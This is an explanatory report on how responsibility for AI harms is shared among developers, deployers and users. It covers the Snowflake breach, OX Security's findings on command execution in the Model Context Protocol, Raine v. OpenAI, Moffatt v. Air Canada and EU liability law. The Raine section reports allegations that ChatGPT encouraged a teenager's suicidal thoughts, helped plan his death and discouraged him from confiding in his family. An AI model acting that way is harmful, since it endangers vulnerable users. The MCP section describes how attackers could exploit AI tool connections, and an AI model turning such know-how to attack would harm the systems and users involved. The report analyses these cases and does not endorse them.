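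Saeri and colleagues didn't compare outcomes under different allocations of responsibility, so their study doesn't show which works best. They also didn't ask which safeguards were effective or what they would cost. They describe the disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that more data wouldn't settle them. The panel was also unrepresentative in ways that might matter. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and only nine panellists said they worked for a frontier AI company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though it had no influence over the analysis. Banks deploy other companies' models, so they stand to gain from a finding that developers are mainly responsible.

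Saeri and colleagues note that several parties with their own safeguards can provide defence in depth, where one catches what another misses. But sharing duties can also create an "accountability sink", in which nobody takes responsibility because everybody shares it. They add that the parties at the top of the ratings might fail together, because competition puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules. They would still share responsibility, but would keep most of it with developers and governance bodies and treat everyone else's work as an extra layer.

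### The cloud as one comparison among several

Participants in AI Singapore's roundtable considered cloud computing and other comparisons. Each leads to a different division of duties and has an obvious weakness.

| A model is like | What follows for the division of duties | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A manufactured component | The developer made important design choices, so it carries more of the burden | Component makers often know what product their part will go into |
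| A raw material | The developer answers for general quality, and the deployer for the finished product | Developers deliberately shape how a model behaves |
| A cloud service | Supplier and customer share the work of managing risk | A rented server mostly does what the customer's software tells it to do |
| A product of its training data | Whoever controls the data answers for the resulting output, so a deployer that fine-tunes takes on more | It is often hard to trace an answer to particular data |
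| A university graduate | The developer doesn't answer for what the model does later, especially if it is open source | A university can't recall its graduates, but a developer can withdraw a model it hosts |

Suppose a retailer's chatbot misleads a shopper about refunds. If the model is treated as a component, the shopper might trace the fault past the retailer to the developer, but if it is treated as a raw material, the retailer will probably have to answer alone. Starting with the cloud comparison therefore settles part of the argument before anyone discusses the facts. The component comparison seems to fit a closed model better, since only the developer knows its design in detail, than an open model, whose deployer can find out more.

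The roundtable, which Google's charitable arm funded, nevertheless favoured a shared responsibility framework. Norhashim recommends that regulators define this framework for the stage when people use the system, and help develop versions for the earlier stages. He treats deployers as the focal point for allocating responsibility, because they know their industry and deal with users directly. Singapore's 2024 framework instead gave developers the leading role.

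Whoever takes the lead, companies would have to write much of the division of duties into contracts, and many customers can't negotiate them. Norhashim notes that when there are few developers to choose from, deployers may face "take it or leave it" terms. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a large supplier depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the supplier for its whole product. The supplier can therefore disclaim responsibility for what happens through its service and reserve the right to change or withdraw it. This makes IMDA's advice to settle security and data protection terms by contract much more useful to a bank than to a small shop.

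The law can strengthen the customer's position. Norhashim mentions legislation on unfair contract terms, which limits how much risk a company can shift onto the other party. Reed and colleagues describe a more direct method from British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to make sure their outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms.

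Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar terms for agents, whose unwanted actions are hard to predict. Regulators could instead supervise the suppliers directly, but a global supplier might then face conflicting rules from different countries. An ordinary retailer usually has no equivalent of the financial rule to cite, so for now it will mostly have to accept the terms offered or choose a less risky use for its chatbot.

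## Where the two sides disagree, and what disputes so far show

Defenders and critics of the shared responsibility model disagree about whether a supplier may leave a job to its customers when it could do that job for all of them at once, how much an ordinary user should have to do, and whether a duty matters if nobody can enforce it. Disputes since 2024 give some evidence on each of these questions but settle none of them.

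### Jobs that a supplier could do for everyone

In 2024, criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. Snowflake and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, notified at least 165 customers that they might be affected, according to the training organisation SANS (2024). Ticketmaster was one of them. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Mandiant found the thieves had logged in with customers' own passwords, which malware had collected from infected computers. They had not exploited a flaw in Snowflake's platform.

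Under the usual cloud division of duties, this is the customers' failure, because they are responsible for accounts and access. SecurityWeek reported that the affected accounts lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The accounts also had no restrictions on which networks could connect, and the customers had not changed passwords that had long been exposed. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* said the victims had not given proper attention to securing their credentials.

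Snowflake took the same view. In a joint statement with Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike, which TechTarget quoted, it said it had no evidence that its staff's credentials had caused the thefts. An attacker had accessed a former employee's demo accounts, but these held no sensitive data. Snowflake also told reporters that its shared responsibility model made customers responsible for enforcing MFA.

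That was a fair description of the chart, but Snowflake had chosen to let people log in with only a password. In July 2024, it gave administrators a way to require MFA for everyone in their account. In September, it announced that MFA would be the default for human users of accounts created from October onwards, and in December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins, originally by November 2025.

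Customers still have to enrol their staff and remove people who leave, so the division of duties has hardly changed, but a customer that does nothing is now much safer. This is good evidence for setting safe defaults, since well over a hundred companies, some of them large, had apparently missed the same precaution. One drawback is that software that logs in automatically can't answer a prompt on a phone, so it needs another secure method. Comparing account thefts before and after the change would show how much the default achieved.

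The dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about whether a safer default would work. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025 but still maintains the reference code, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

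An application can use MCP to start a helper program on the same computer. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that Anthropic's code runs the start-up command it receives without checking that the command launches a genuine helper. If an application lets outsiders influence that command, they may be able to take over the machine. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes this as a design decision that developers unknowingly inherit.

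OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, including more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. It also cites 150 million downloads, a poor measure of exposure because one developer can download the same package many times. OX's tests are better evidence, since its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and nine of the 11 MCP directories they tried accepted a malicious test upload.

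Reports of Anthropic's response mix its own words with OX's account of them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a hostile blog post whose author promotes his own security software, quotes Anthropic as telling OX that "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as also telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it required "explicit user permission for the file change". OX says Anthropic also called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the protocol and made developers responsible for checking inputs. The clearest direct quotation about developers' responsibility comes from another company, LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. It told OX that checking untrusted inputs was the application author's responsibility.

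Anthropic's point about permission is stronger for coding tools than for some public servers. A programmer using a coding tool may see the proposed change and refuse it. OX itself reported that Windsurf was the only coding tool it tested in which an attack needed no action from the user. But permission offers little protection on a public server if an outsider can change the settings without review.

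The design also has a reasonable defence. The feature exists to start programs, and a program that someone has chosen to run can already do damage. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that this kind of connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't limit what the program can do. Companies that run helpers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. A software developer commenting under the Tom's Hardware article added that filtering commands could break legitimate ones, and that an attacker who controlled the helper could move the malicious code inside it.

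OX replies that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the same weakness. It proposed that Anthropic's code accept only approved commands, or only helpers described in a manifest (a file declaring what a program is and does). SecurityWeek, in *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, partly supports both sides. It considers it fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, so a careful developer can protect an installation. But OX's many successful attacks suggest that many developers don't.

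Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, filtered the commands it accepted, but OX got past the filter. This weakens the argument that developers can solve the problem by checking inputs. It also raises doubts about OX's own proposal, because a central list of approved commands might have similar gaps. But a central list would be easier to fix, because one update could reach every application whose developer installed it.

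The US National Security Agency reviewed the protocol more broadly in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It concluded that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and warned that developers can deploy MCP servers quickly without understanding the risks. It mostly advises organisations that use MCP, for example to isolate tools and check their inputs, but it also asks for clearer protocol specifications.

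Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, application makers that offer one-click installation of local helpers must already get the user's consent before running the installation command. This is a sensible use of a shared standard because it requires all of them to do what careful companies were already doing. It helps much less on a server where nobody is watching the screen.

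OX also suggested a compromise in which developers would have to explicitly switch on a "dangerous mode" before using the riskiest configurations. This looks like the best of its proposals. Developers who needed the feature could keep it, while those who had never thought about the risk would have to decide whether to accept it. Anthropic could test the idea by running existing applications on a version that has this mode. If few applications broke and most of OX's attacks failed, Anthropic's case for leaving the job to developers would be weak. If many broke and attackers easily found another route, that case would look much stronger.

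### What an end user can reasonably carry

Unlike developers using MCP, who at least know they are building software, a member of the public who opens a chatbot may know almost nothing about how it works. Critics already object when companies respond to harm by pointing to the user's behaviour, and *Raine v. OpenAI* is the hardest test of that objection so far.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims included negligence and defective design.

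In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that any harm was due at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, and cited its terms of use. Under those terms, users under 18 needed a parent's or guardian's consent, and users were not to use the service for self-harm, bypass its safeguards, or rely on its output as their only source of factual information. OpenAI also said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

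The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act. He also said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when, according to the family, ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note. In an amended complaint in October, the family had alleged that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm before Adam died, so that the model would continue conversations it had once refused.

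If these terms are read as a division of duties, they make a child responsible for obtaining consent, recognising a dangerous use and stopping. OpenAI was much better placed to do some of this, because it could check ages, end a conversation or alert someone. The 100 referrals help OpenAI by showing that it had a safeguard that often operated. But they also suggest that its system repeatedly recognised the danger, which makes it harder to argue that Adam was responsible for the rest.

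OpenAI is limited in what it could do. Strict age checks would require many adults to hand over identity documents, and some people will get around any safeguard. Ending a conversation with someone in distress might also leave that person more isolated. These are good reasons to be careful about which duties to give a developer, but weaker reasons to give those duties to a teenager instead.

Breaching a product's terms does not always defeat a user's product liability claim in California. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A jury can also reduce compensation to reflect the user's share of the fault. OpenAI would find it hard to show that it could not have foreseen a teenager using ChatGPT without permission or talking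 to it about suicide. Partial fault is probably the more realistic argument, although a jury may be reluctant to assign much fault to a 16-year-old in crisis.

The litigation has moved slowly. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), in February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. *Raine* is probably among them, since it is a wrongful death suit in the same court. By then, no jury had considered the argument about misuse.

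A trial could establish what OpenAI's systems detected, what its staff knew and which safeguards they had considered. It would not settle how much responsibility users in general should bear, because an adult who deliberately defeats a filter is in a different position from Adam. Evidence on how well safeguards work would help more with that question. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link an account to a teenager's and restrict how ChatGPT responds. If few parents use them, or teenagers easily avoid them, OpenAI will have moved a duty from the child to the parents, and the duty will still not be met.

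### Whether a duty needs a remedy behind it

Jake Moffatt got a remedy for a chatbot's mistake without a shared responsibility model to assign duties. In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada did not in fact allow claims after travel, and it refused the refund.

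In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved everything the claim required: Air Canada owed him a duty of care, its statement was untrue, it had been careless in making the statement, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

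Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

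The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. In effect, it refused to make the customer responsible for checking the answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada ruling supports IMDA's view that the deployer should remain accountable to the public. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot, or whether the error came from its software or from the airline's instructions. Moffatt had dealt with Air Canada, which could settle any dispute with a supplier later.

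The decision has limited reach, though. It doesn't bind other courts, the sum was small, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. No supplier was a party, so the tribunal had no reason to decide how a deployer and a developer should share the cost. The decision also came before any serious test of how this reasoning applies to an agent that several companies built together.

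Singapore wanted safety nets behind its division of duties because of harder cases like these. Such cases are also why it matters that CoSAI leaves consequences to others. Singapore's framework cited two EU proposals as examples of how the law could help, but only one was adopted.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. People bringing fault-based claims therefore still depend mainly on national law.

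The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by about the same date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

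The directive is particularly useful when several companies contributed. Suppose a company sells a health app built on another company's model, and a defect in the model leads the app to give advice that injures someone. The injured person could pursue:

- the company that made the app, or that sold it under its own name
- the maker of a defective component, which could include the model developer
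- the importer, or the maker's authorised representative in the EU, if the maker is outside the EU
- a company that substantially modified the product after its original maker had lost control of it.

A distributor can also become liable if it fails to identify one of these companies when the injured person asks. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them, which can then seek a contribution from the others. Companies can't exclude or limit their liability to the injured person by contract.

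A model developer could still escape liability by showing that the defect came from the app's design rather than from the model. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also excluded. If a company builds an open-source model of this kind into a commercial product, the injured person can pursue that company. This fits the idea that a deployer takes on more responsibility when it downloads an open-weight model, although it may be hard to decide when a large company's free release counts as non-commercial.

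The directive also limits how far companies can rely on warnings. Its recitals (the explanatory text before the legal articles) state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that makers should expect foreseeable misuse by groups such as children. This would make a defence like OpenAI's in *Raine* harder to use in Europe, though a court could still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

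The directive leaves large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. It also doesn't cover a breach of privacy by itself, so if a retailer's chatbot leaked a shopper's address, the shopper would need to use data protection law. A business that lost money because its supplier's agent failed would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

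Assigned duties can matter even without strong liability, because companies have their own reasons to avoid an incident. Snowflake's customers had a duty to protect their logins and plenty to lose from a theft, but many still failed to do so. Stronger liability might have made them more careful, or it might have led them to spend more on lawyers and insurance. Researchers could use the new EU rules to study this by comparing how much testing companies do on similar products inside and outside the EU, and by checking whether suppliers start giving deployers better information about their models.

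A chart of duties should become more useful under these rules, even though an injured person can ignore it. A company that has paid the whole claim and wants some of the money back from the others will need to show what each of them had agreed to do.
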